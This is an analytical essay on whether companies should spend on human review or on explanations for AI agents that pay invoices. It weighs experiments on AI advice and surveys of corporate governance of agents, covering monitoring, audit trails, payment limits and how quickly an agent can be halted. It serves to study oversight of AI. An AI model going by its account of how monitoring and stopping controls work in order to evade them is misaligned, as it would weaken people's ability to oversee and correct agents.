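This experiment supports the MIT Sloan Management Review panel's majority view more than Lane and colleagues' experiment does. The explanation gave loan officers a fact about the model that they could not have learned from the loan file, while GPT-4's rationale mostly gave screeners an argument for its recommendation. The overrides reduced both discrimination and the lender's profit, so whether they were improvements depends on the measure.

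A company should not rely solely on people to open explanations they may prefer not to see. A recruiter whose bonus depends on filling posts quickly might not click the button that shows why the agent ranked a candidate low. If discrimination is the concern, an auditor whose pay does not depend on the result should examine the explanations across many decisions.

### Whether outcomes alone justify explanations

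Some philosophers argue that a reliable system needs no explanation. Writing about medicine in 2019, Alex John London argued that doctors have long used effective treatments without knowing why they worked. Choosing an explainable but less accurate system could harm patients because it would miss more diseases. Maya Krishnan added that companies can detect discrimination from the pattern of a system's decisions, without examining its internal workings.

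Buijsman (2026) replies in *Accuracy is not all you need!* (*Minds and Machines*) that even someone who cares only about outcomes has reason to want explanations. What matters is the accuracy of the final decision, and a person usually decides whether to follow the system's advice. An accurate system can lead to poor decisions if people ignore its good advice or accept its bad advice.

Buijsman cites an experiment on each failure. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice from an AI that was right 86% of the time. They scored 53.9% with the advice and 55.5% without it, mainly because they kept their original answer 72% of the time when the AI disagreed with them. In the other, 181 recruiters evaluated job candidates with an AI's help. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate, because they put in less effort.

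Explanations could help with both failures if they made good advice easier to accept and bad advice easier to spot. They could also help after the decision. A rejected applicant may accept the facts but dispute the reasoning, which is difficult without knowing it. Engineers who know why a system failed may be able to fix the cause and prevent the next error. Over several years, a system that people can correct may do better than one that started out more accurate.

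Buijsman admits there is little evidence that explanations help reviewers. Experiments with explanations that rank inputs or give counterfactuals have mostly found little or no improvement in decisions. Buijsman replies that participants in these experiments could not predict the system's behaviour any better after reading the explanations, so they had not gained any understanding. If so, the experiments show that current methods explain badly, but leave open whether real understanding would help.

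If an explanation counts as real only when it helps, no experiment can refute the claim that real explanations help. A company has to choose among the explanations it can get, and whether those help depends on the task. Explanations helped with the law school questions and with exposing a biased loan model, but they did not improve decisions about the MIT Solve proposals.

Buijsman also concedes that outcomes give no reason to reject an opaque system if it leads to better results despite these difficulties. The newest account of the MIT Solve experiment reports a similar case, in which the bare recommendation improved decisions and the rationale did not. If only outcomes matter, the organisers should have withheld the rationale from the screeners.

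Besides outcomes, Buijsman draws on arguments that people need reasons in order to plan their lives, defend their interests and hold others to account, however accurate the decisions are. The experiments do not weaken these arguments, because none measured what happened to the people whose proposals or loan applications failed.

These arguments don't require the reviewer to read the rationale before deciding. MIT Solve could have given its screeners only the recommendation, asked them to record their own reasons for failing a proposal, and sent those reasons to the entrant. The entrant would then receive an explanation from the person who made the decision. This only works if the screeners judged the proposal themselves, since reasons invented after following GPT-4's recommendation would be no more faithful than GPT-4's own.

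### Keeping the agent's advice out of the decision

Buijsman proposes changing the system's role so that people can explain the final decision without having to explain the AI. One example is a medical system that suggests which tests to run on a patient who may have sepsis. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from the test results and can explain it in ordinary medical terms. Another is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, in which one radiologist and one AI system examined each scan independently, and a patient went on to further tests if either found something suspicious.

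The example closest to the invoice agent comes from a health insurer. An AI system scores each claim, and those with high scores are paid automatically. The company sends the rest to employees, who evaluate them without seeing any AI advice. A person has therefore considered every rejected claim and can explain the rejection.

The invoice company could adopt the same design. The agent would pay routine invoices by itself and refer doubtful ones to a clerk, with the documents but no recommendation, so the clerk could not simply approve the agent's view. The clerk would have to check each referred invoice in full, though, so the company could not refer as many.

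The analogy with insurance claims is weak for forged invoices. Buijsman says approved claims don't need contesting, because the claimant got what they wanted, but approving a forged invoice does harm, and the real supplier has every reason to contest the payment. The company therefore still needs an audit trail for the payments the agent makes alone, and regular checks on a sample of them.

### Where the trade-off is real

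Oversight and explanation compete most directly for reviewers' time. If reviewing an invoice takes four minutes with a rationale and three without one, providing the rationale leaves less time for other invoices. Removing the need for a review, for example by having the payment system reject any bank account not on file, can save more time than either approach.

Human oversight also slows work. Léonard Boussioux, one of the researchers in the MIT Solve experiment, says in the Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat* that experts examined GPT-4's suggestions so closely that the AI did not make screening faster. The experts ended up agreeing with most of them. For decisions that can't wait, such as freezing a stolen bank card, the company can prepare the explanation afterwards.

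A company may also have to choose between a simple model that people can follow and a complex one they cannot. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, although people usually assume the complex model is more accurate. A fixed rule is enough for comparing two bank accounts, but the choice is harder when fixed rules fail, such as when an order is split over several invoices.

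Simple models can have a disadvantage too. Brown, in an article for MIT Sloan, reports research by Kellogg and colleagues suggesting that people may be more inclined to second-guess an algorithm when they can see how it works. This helps them catch its errors, but it leads to worse decisions when the algorithm is usually better than the person overruling it.

A company can't always give outsiders a precise explanation, since a fraudster could use it to get past the checks. Human oversight can partly replace explanation in these cases. A supplier whose payment the company has held could ask a named employee to review the case again, and the employee could see the fraud rules without disclosing them. The company could also publish information about the system as a whole, such as its purpose, its error rates and how well its reviewers perform. Buijsman notes that this lets people object to the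 system in general but gives them little help in challenging a particular decision. Where EU law entitles someone to an explanation, the company cannot offer a second review instead.

### Whether an extra minute pays for itself

The rule for when a review pays, p × L × q > c, can also be used to test an explanation. An explanation pays for itself if

p × L × Δq > e

where Δq is the increase in the reviewer's catch rate and e is the cost of reading the explanation. A clerk who costs £40 an hour costs about 67p a minute. Suppose a rationale adds one minute to the review of a £2,000 invoice, and 1% of such invoices are wrong. Each percentage point added to the catch rate prevents an average loss of 20p, so the rationale must add more than about 3.3 points to be worth reading.

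The required improvement depends heavily on the invoice.

| Invoice | Chance of error | Improvement in catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| £500, ordinary | 1% | 13.3 points |
| £2,000, ordinary | 1% | 3.3 points |
| £14,000, ordinary | 1% | 0.5 points |
| £2,000, changed bank account | 20% | 0.2 points |

The experiments by Cohen and colleagues show how much rationales could help or hurt. If rationales had the same effect on clerks as explanations had on the law school questions, the catch rate would rise from 35.0% to 47.5%, and the company would gain £2.50 on each £2,000 invoice at a cost of 67p. If they had the same effect as explanations had on the visual puzzles, the catch rate would fall from 37.5% to 16.2%, and the company would lose £4.26 on each review on top of the 67p. These figures are only illustrations, because clerks checking invoices may respond differently from students solving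 puzzles.

A rationale can also save money by preventing mistaken rejections. If clerks reject 2% of correct invoices, at £30 each, and a rationale halves that rate, the company saves about 30p per review. The rationale then needs to raise the catch rate by just under 2 percentage points to cover its cost. An explanation that saves time, such as a highlighted mismatch between two bank accounts, is worth having as long as it doesn't lower the catch rate by much.

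The test becomes stricter if the company cannot hire more clerks. A clerk can review 20 invoices an hour at three minutes each, but only 15 at four minutes each. If the skipped invoices are as risky as the others, the rationale must raise the catch rate by a third, for example from 30% to 40%, for the clerk to catch as many problems as before.

Small improvements are hard to measure. The company could plant known errors and show rationales to half of its clerks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of errors caught, it would need nearly 400 planted errors in each group. Detecting a rise of 3.3 points would take about 3,500 in each. The company can realistically find out whether rationales help or harm a great deal, but not whether they help just enough to justify the extra minute. If a trial finds no clear effect on ordinary invoices, showing only the records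 is the safer choice because it takes less time.

### Where to spend the money

Where the money should go depends mostly on whether a reviewer can check the result of a decision against a record without knowing the agent's reasons, and on whether someone outside the company needs those reasons to object. The table excludes cases where the law already requires a review or an explanation.

| Situation | Spend on | Example |
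|---|---|---|
| A reviewer can check the result against reliable records, and mistakes are expensive | Review, with the records on the approval screen | Paying a £14,000 invoice |
| Mistakes are small and reversible, there are too many cases to review, and the people affected will notice errors | Explanation on request, drawn from the audit trail, with a contact who can correct mistakes | Holding a small invoice because its order number is missing |
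| No record settles whether the result is right, and it seriously affects someone | Both, with the reviewer judging first and an independent auditor checking for bias | Rejecting a job applicant |
| Reviewers miss most planted errors, explanations don't help them, and mistakes are expensive or irreversible | Tighter limits on what the agent can do | Changing a supplier's bank details |

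## What surveys of companies report

Surveys differ widely on how well companies govern their agents. In one, 85% of senior executives reported that their companies were putting continuous monitoring of agents in place. In another, only 25% of chief information officers said they could fully monitor all their agents in real time. Both figures may be right, because the surveys asked different questions.

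A company that reports having "AI governance" may have any of five things:

- a written policy on the use of AI
- named owners who answer for particular systems
- stated limits on what an agent may decide alone, such as the £10,000 limit on unreviewed payments
- monitoring, with an audit trail of what the agent did
- a tested ability to stop an agent and reconstruct its actions.

A manager can write a policy in a week. To find out whether the company can stop its agent, someone has to try.

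### One poll that covers most of the list

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, asked about most of these arrangements in a single poll in early 2026. More than 3,400 professionals in audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology answered. The table combines two releases from the poll, ISACA (2026) and ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026).

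| Arrangement | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | A formal, comprehensive AI policy | 38% |
| Written policy | A limited policy | 30% |
| Named owners | The board or executives, the technology chief or the security chief would be responsible for serious harm | 59% |
| Limits | People approve most AI actions before they take effect | 36% |
| Monitoring | People review selected decisions or patterns afterwards | 26% |
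| Stopping | They could halt an AI system within an hour of a security incident | 32% |
| Reconstructing | They are confident that the company could investigate and explain a serious incident | 43% |

About two-thirds of respondents have some written policy, and about a third report the arrangements most likely to prevent or stop a bad payment. The shares for other arrangements do not fall steadily between these two figures, partly because the questions measure different things. For example, respondents need only an opinion to name the board as responsible, but a company has to prepare to be able to halt a system within an hour. Approval and later review also appear to be alternative answers to one question, so a company that does both had to choose one.

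ISACA's releases do not show how the answers overlap, so the 32% who could halt a system quickly may or may not be among the 38% with a comprehensive policy. The percentages are shares of respondents, not companies, and some respondents may work for the same company. The questions concern AI in general, so an answer may describe a chatbot rather than an agent.

### Written policies

The evidence of change over time is best for AI policies, because ISACA has published a figure for three years running. ISACA's *AI use booms while training lags* reports that 28% of organisations had a formal, comprehensive policy in 2025, up from 15% in 2024 and more than double the 2023 share. Some of the growth probably reflects companies that had only recently let staff use AI, since the share that permit generative AI rose from 42% to 59% between 2024 and 2025.

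A policy may have little effect on daily work. In a survey by AuditBoard, which sells audit and risk software, only a quarter of businesses had a fully implemented AI governance programme, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Only a quarter of businesses have a fully implemented AI governance program*. In ISACA's summary of its poll, Keith Bloomfield-DeWeese says that many enterprises have set out principles such as accountability and human oversight but struggle to turn them into day-to-day workflows and controls for AI.

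The invoice company could have a policy that requires "appropriate human oversight" of payments. A survey respondent might well call that policy comprehensive, although it would not have made anyone compare the two bank accounts.

### Named owners

None of these surveys asked whether a named person is accountable for each agent. ISACA asked who would be responsible for harm, but the answers show what respondents believe, and two colleagues could name different people. One in five respondents did not know. A separate release, ISACA (2026), covers the 681 European respondents. One in five of them also did not know, but 38% named the board or an executive, compared with 28% worldwide.

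Other surveys cover which department is in charge. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, and Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, draws on a survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories. Privacy had primary responsibility for AI governance in 22% of organisations, legal and compliance in 22%, and IT in 17%, while 39% had an AI governance committee. Having a committee doesn't mean that any of its members has to explain a bad payment by the invoice agent.

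By contrast, 56% of the 310 American business leaders in PwC's *2025 Responsible AI survey* (2025) said that IT, engineering, data and AI teams now lead this work. PwC ran its survey more than a year after the IAPP and drew respondents from business management, whereas people who answer a privacy association's survey may be more likely to work in organisations where privacy has a large role.

PwC also asked how effectively companies put responsible AI into practice in eight areas, including "Clear roles and accountability for AI decisions". This is the closest any of the surveys comes to asking about ownership, but the published chart shows only the share of companies that answered "very effective", and only for the later three of four stages of maturity. It leaves out the 18% of companies that were still building basic policies and were probably the most likely to lack clear roles. PwC also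 asked which department leads and offered "No clear owner" as an answer, but left that answer out of the chart.

HFS Research's *AI Transformation* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 500 companies, 80% said accountability for AI was unclear. This seems to conflict with ISACA's poll, where only 20% did not know who would be responsible for harm. Both results could be accurate if many people assume that the board is ultimately responsible but don't know who is responsible below it. At the invoice company, people would then know that the board must answer for the £14,000, but not whether to question the payments manager or the engineer.

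### Limits on what agents may decide alone

KPMG's *As AI Agents Scale Across the Enterprise, Who Is Accountable* (2026) reports that 63% of organisations required human validation of AI agents' outputs in the first quarter of 2026, up from 22% a year earlier. The article does not give the number of respondents. Companies have probably become more cautious, given the size of the rise, but the figure does not show which outputs a person must validate or when.

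The invoice company could truthfully tell KPMG that it requires human validation, because a clerk approves payments above £10,000. ISACA's question would be harder for the company to answer, because the clerk approves some payments in advance but not most. In ISACA's survey, 36% of respondents report approval beforehand and another 26% report review afterwards, so the two surveys would be roughly consistent if KPMG's respondents counted later review as validation.

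KPMG's 63% is also larger than the 54% of organisations in the same survey that were actively deploying agents. Either KPMG asked a narrower group this question, or some companies reported rules for agents they had not yet deployed.

A rule that someone must validate an agent's output does not itself limit what the agent can do. A company could require a clerk to glance at every payment and still let the agent pay any sum to any account. Some limits also exist that nobody calls governance, such as payment software that accepts only accounts already on file. A survey would need to ask companies what their agents cannot do and who can change those limits.

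Demand for such limits is likely to grow. *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission?* (Kleppe, Mills and colleagues, 2025), an article for the consultancy BCG, cites an executive survey in which 10% of organisations had given AI decision-making powers. Respondents expected this to rise to 35% within three years.

### What "mature" governance of agents includes

The most widely quoted figure on agents comes from Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026). Of 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries, 21% reported that their company had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Deloitte prints the questions behind its charts, but not the one behind this figure. It also does not define "mature", so one respondent may have meant a signed policy and another enforced payment limits.

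A later Deloitte article goes further than the report, describing roughly 80% of the organisations as lacking mature governance capabilities "such as" clear boundaries for agents, real-time monitoring and audit trails. The report gives one overall figure and no separate results for those three capabilities, so it does not show that 80% lack audit trails. A company might keep excellent logs but set no limits on its agents.

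The 21% is a share of all companies surveyed, 77% of which used agents minimally or not at all, so some of those without a mature model may have had little to govern. Deloitte does not report a separate figure for companies whose agents can already move money or change records, which would be more useful. The survey ended in September 2025, and 74% of the companies expected to use agents at least moderately within two years, so the result may already be out of date.

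### Monitoring and audit trails

In EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, a survey of 975 top executives, the figure for continuous monitoring was 85%, and 80% were implementing a process for escalating unexpected behaviour by agents. Dataiku's *Decision 3 of 7*, based on a Harris Poll survey of 600 chief information officers, reports that 25% were completely able to monitor all agents in production in real time. Dataiku's question was much stricter than EY's, and the company sells a platform for building and running AI systems.

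A company that monitors nine of its ten agents counts towards EY's 85%, but not towards Dataiku's 25%. A company that has bought monitoring software but not yet connected it also counts towards EY's figure, because EY included measures that companies were still implementing. EY surveyed executives across the business, while Dataiku surveyed chief information officers, who are more likely to know which agents produce no logs.

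EY's other results make its 85% figure look optimistic. Only half of the companies that let employees build their own agents with simple tools have high visibility into what those employees are building. Among companies that forbid the practice, 12% say they cannot see whether it is happening, which means they could not monitor any agents built against the rules. In another EY survey, published in March 2026, 78% of leaders agreed that AI adoption was outpacing their ability to manage the risks, according to IBTimes UK's *Agentic AI Needs an 'Adult in the Room'* (2026).

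None of these questions covers what the records contain. Most organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey could not very clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. A company can monitor an agent continuously but record too little information to explain a particular decision afterwards.

### Stopping an agent and explaining what it did

In ISACA's survey, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 7% thought it would take more than an hour. Of all respondents, 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. Many people may be in both "did not know" groups, but at least 17% of respondents knew whether there was a process and did not know how long a shutdown would take.

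The invoice agent would make about 125 payments in an hour. In Europe, 21% of respondents said they could halt a system within half an hour. ISACA's European release suggests that a faulty system could run for longer than that in most organisations, but this counts "don't know" answers as slow ones. A privacy officer may not know how quickly the engineers could stop a system. "Don't know" is still a worrying answer from a security specialist, who might be the person on duty.

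ISACA also says 43% of respondents had "high confidence" that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators. In its own summary of the same poll, it describes this group as "completely or fairly confident". The difference matters because, in the European figures, 42% were confident but only 11% were completely confident.

Nobody in these surveys reported the result of a test. The invoice company could run one in an afternoon. The payments manager would withdraw the agent's bank credentials without warning and time how long payments took to stop. The manager would then pick one of last month's payments and ask an engineer to work out, from the audit trail alone, what the agent had read, which rules applied and who had approved the payment.

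EY tested its respondents' knowledge by asking them to match five AI-related risks with the right controls. Only 12% got all five right. The share was 11% among chief risk officers, 6% among chief executives, and about a quarter among chief information and technology officers. EY decided which controls counted as right, so some wrong answers may have been reasonable disagreements. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that the same executives could accurately judge whether their company's monitoring works.

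### What practitioners describe in interviews

Interviews can show what a company means when it reports having a committee or a policy. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and Britain about how their industries handle the trustworthiness of AI for *Trust and Transparency in AI*. All worked at organisations that used AI in core business processes and had governance mechanisms in place. The organisations ranged in size from fewer than 50 staff to more than 100,000.

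Ten of the 15 wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and ten described departments that work in isolation, with compliance staff often cut off from the rest of the business. Three people mentioned AI councils or steering committees, and all three also wanted clearer responsibility. Their companies could have reported a committee in the IAPP's survey even though it had not made responsibilities clear to the people working there.

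Ten participants said they had to have blind faith that suppliers were complying with the rules. Three participants, all among these ten, observed that people see the provider or developer of an AI system as accountable for it. A deployer that takes this view may think it has an accountable owner, but that owner works for another company and may not know how the deployer uses the system. The invoice company would make this mistake if it assumed that the platform firm checked bank accounts.

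Thirteen participants described a rush to introduce AI without properly considering the risks. Eight mentioned a lack of tools for assessing AI systems. Two said auditors face financial pressure to approve a company's compliance, which is a reason to be cautious about survey answers that rely on a compliance certificate.

McCormack and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks and did not include machine learning engineers. Participants talked about AI in general and sometimes about the whole industry, so the counts do not show that ten of the 15 employers lacked clear owners. They do show that a company can have both formal arrangements and confusion about responsibility.

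Deloitte interviewed 15 executives and AI leaders alongside its survey. Some had learned that AI models were in use without formal oversight or monitoring. One discovered that their company had no clear list of the AI tools and models it was running, because teams had developed them without central tracking. A survey respondent in that company would have answered only for the systems they knew about, and the systems left out would have been those least likely to have an owner.

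A former vice president at a telecommunications company told Deloitte that agents would at first create more work for staff, who would have to monitor the agents' figures and respond whenever an agent needed approval. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers, some of whom only skimmed their agents' summaries. If staff do the same, their employers can still truthfully report that a person approves the work.

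### Who answered and who paid

| Survey | When people answered | Who answered | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA | February 2026 in Europe | Over 3,400 audit, security and privacy professionals | Training and credentials, including for AI audit and risk |
| Deloitte | August to September 2025 | 3,235 leaders at companies that use AI daily | Consulting and audit |
| PwC | 26 September to 2 October 2025 | 310 US leaders, director level or above | Consulting and audit |
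| KPMG | First quarter of 2026 | Number not stated | Consulting and audit |
| EY | Not stated | 975 top executives | Consulting and audit |
| Dataiku | Not stated | 600 chief information officers | An AI platform |
| HFS Research | Published April 2026 | 500 companies | Altimetrik, which commissioned it, sells AI engineering |
| *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* | Spring 2024 | Over 670 people | Professional training and governance software |

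Almost every sponsor of these surveys earns money from helping companies with AI or its governance, which gives it a reason to publish alarming figures. Favorable figures can also make its services attractive. EY, for example, reports high rates of monitoring and presents governance as a route to higher profits. Sponsors may influence the wording of a question, or which result becomes the headline, more than they influence the answers.

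Respondents often rate their own work. Deloitte required its respondents to influence, make or oversee decisions on AI in their organisation, and half of them were IT leaders. These people are well placed to know what their organisation has in place, but they have a reason to describe it favourably. In PwC's survey, the same person chose the company's stage of maturity and rated how effective its governance was. Of those who chose the "strategic" stage, 78% rated their company very effective at defining its priorities, compared with 35% at the "training" stage. A gap like this is to be expected, because an optimistic manager would give high answers to both questions.

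PwC reports that 69% of companies at the strategic stage have evaluation and testing capabilities for agents "in place or planned". That figure can include companies that have no such capabilities yet but plan to add them.

Deloitte surveyed only organisations with at least one AI system in daily use, which most British businesses did not have in 2025. Its finding that 21% had mature governance of agents therefore describes companies that were ahead of the rest in adopting AI. The share among all companies would probably be much smaller, but most of them would have no agents to govern.

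Sampling error is a minor problem by comparison. If the respondents were random samples, the 95% interval would be about 1.4 points either way around Deloitte's 21%, and about 12 points either way around the 35% for the 65 companies in PwC's training stage. Both margins are far too small to explain why two surveys put the monitoring of agents at 25% and 85%. Larger samples would not help, because the surveys measure different things.

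Few survey questions are repeated from year to year. Answers have improved on three that are: ISACA's on policies, KPMG's on human validation, and Deloitte's on whether companies feel highly prepared in risk and governance. In Deloitte's survey, 30% said yes, up six points from the year before. The three questions cover written rules, requirements and a feeling of readiness, but not how often anyone has used a control successfully.

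### Figures that change as people repeat them

Accounts of the HFS survey differ on what its 14% figure measures. HFS Research's article first gives it as the share of companies that have a coherent AI strategy and have redesigned accountability to match, and later as the share with a clear AI strategy. DBusiness' *86% of All Enterprises Lack a Clear AI Strategy* gives it as the share with "a documented AI strategy with clear goals". All three could be true only if every company with a strategy had also redesigned accountability, which seems unlikely when 80% report that accountability is unclear. The figure is best read as the share with a documented strategy, so it is not evidence about who is accountable for AI.

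HFS Research's article on the survey reports that 72% of employees fear blame if AI experiments fail, but DBusiness describes the respondents as more than 500 senior executives at very large companies. Unless HFS also questioned ordinary staff, the figure measures what executives believe their employees fear.

Kleppe and colleagues seem to attribute another figure to the wrong people. They write that 69% of respondents to an executive survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG agreed that holding agentic AI accountable requires new management approaches. The figure comes from the two organisations' panel of invited experts, which is the subject of the article they link to. The two sources are easy to confuse because the organisations also ran a global executive survey, which Kleppe and colleagues quote elsewhere. The error changes the meaning a good deal, because if the panel had 30 members,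 as it did for the question on explainability, 69% would be about 21 people.

The source of the figure that only 28% of organisations have formally defined oversight roles for AI governance is harder to trace. *AI Accountability*, a trade article (Walker, 2026), attributes it to "a 2025 IAPP survey" without naming the report. The IAPP issued more than one report that year, including *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025), which only members can read. Walker also reports that IT is in charge of AI governance at 25% of organisations, but the figure in the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* is 17%, so the article's figures do not all come from that report.

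Walker infers from the 28% figure that in nearly three-quarters of enterprises nobody is formally responsible for AI compliance, ethics or model accountability. Even if the figure is accurate, this conclusion goes too far, because a company with no defined oversight roles for AI may still have a finance director who is formally accountable for every payment, whether a clerk or an agent makes it.

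AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* cites IAPP research for the claim that 67% of companies give the privacy function primary responsibility for AI governance. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* puts that share at 22%. In that report, 67% of respondents whose privacy function leads on AI governance were confident of complying with the EU AI Act. AdExchanger may have confused the two figures or used a later survey.

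### Whether governance goes with better results

EY makes the strongest claims of a benefit. It reports that companies with a defined set of responsible AI principles had 30% fewer AI-related risks than those without. Companies with real-time monitoring and oversight committees were far more likely to report improvements in revenue growth, cost savings and employee satisfaction. Firms that had lost more than $10 million to AI risks had on average 4.5 of ten correct controls in place, compared with 6.4 for those that had lost $1 million or less.

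The reported losses are hard to interpret. In EY's survey, 99% of companies reported financial losses from AI-related risks, averaging about $4.4 million. The most common risks were breaches of AI regulations (57%) and harm to sustainability goals (55%). Few companies could put an exact price on missing a sustainability goal, so these losses are not comparable with a known sum such as £14,000 sent to a fraudster.

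Similarly, in the HFS survey, the 13% of companies with the most mature use of AI were more than twice as likely as others to report faster, more accurate decisions. But the survey's definition of maturity also includes giving AI a high degree of autonomy in critical workflows, so the benefit could come from using more AI rather than governing it better.

None of these surveys compares companies that name an owner for each agent with companies that do not. EY tests principles, committees and monitoring, which often go together with clear ownership but can exist without it.

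The comparisons also do not show cause and effect. A profitable company can afford both a governance committee and better AI. A manager who is proud of an AI programme may overstate both its controls and its results. Company size could matter too, because a large company can lose $10 million more easily than a small one.

Monitoring biases surveys in the other direction, because companies can report only the incidents they find. Suppose two companies each pay 100 bad invoices a year. One monitors its agent closely and finds 60, while the other finds 20, all through suppliers' complaints. The first company would report three times as many incidents. A survey could therefore make good governance look ineffective or even harmful.

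The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* asked respondents how confident they were that their organisation could comply with the EU AI Act. Where the privacy function led on AI governance, 67% were confident, compared with 52% overall and 36% where IT led. The report concludes that privacy, ethics and compliance departments are probably the better choice to lead. But respondents answered in the spring of 2024, before the Act came into force, so nobody could check whether the confident organisations did comply. Privacy specialists may also be more confident because they know more about regulation than IT staff do. The report is more cautious about committees, noting that it is unclear whether companies adopt AI or set up a committee first.

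Researchers could learn more by assigning the arrangements themselves, as Srinivasan and colleagues did when they gave some teams of AI agents a safety lead and others none. A company with 40 agents could choose 20 at random and name an owner for each, with the authority to change its limits and stop it, then name owners for the other 20 six months later. To compare the groups fairly, the company could plant the same known errors in the work of all 40, so that the number of errors would not depend on how closely anyone was looking. With only 20 agents in each group, the company could detect a large effect but would probably miss a modest one.
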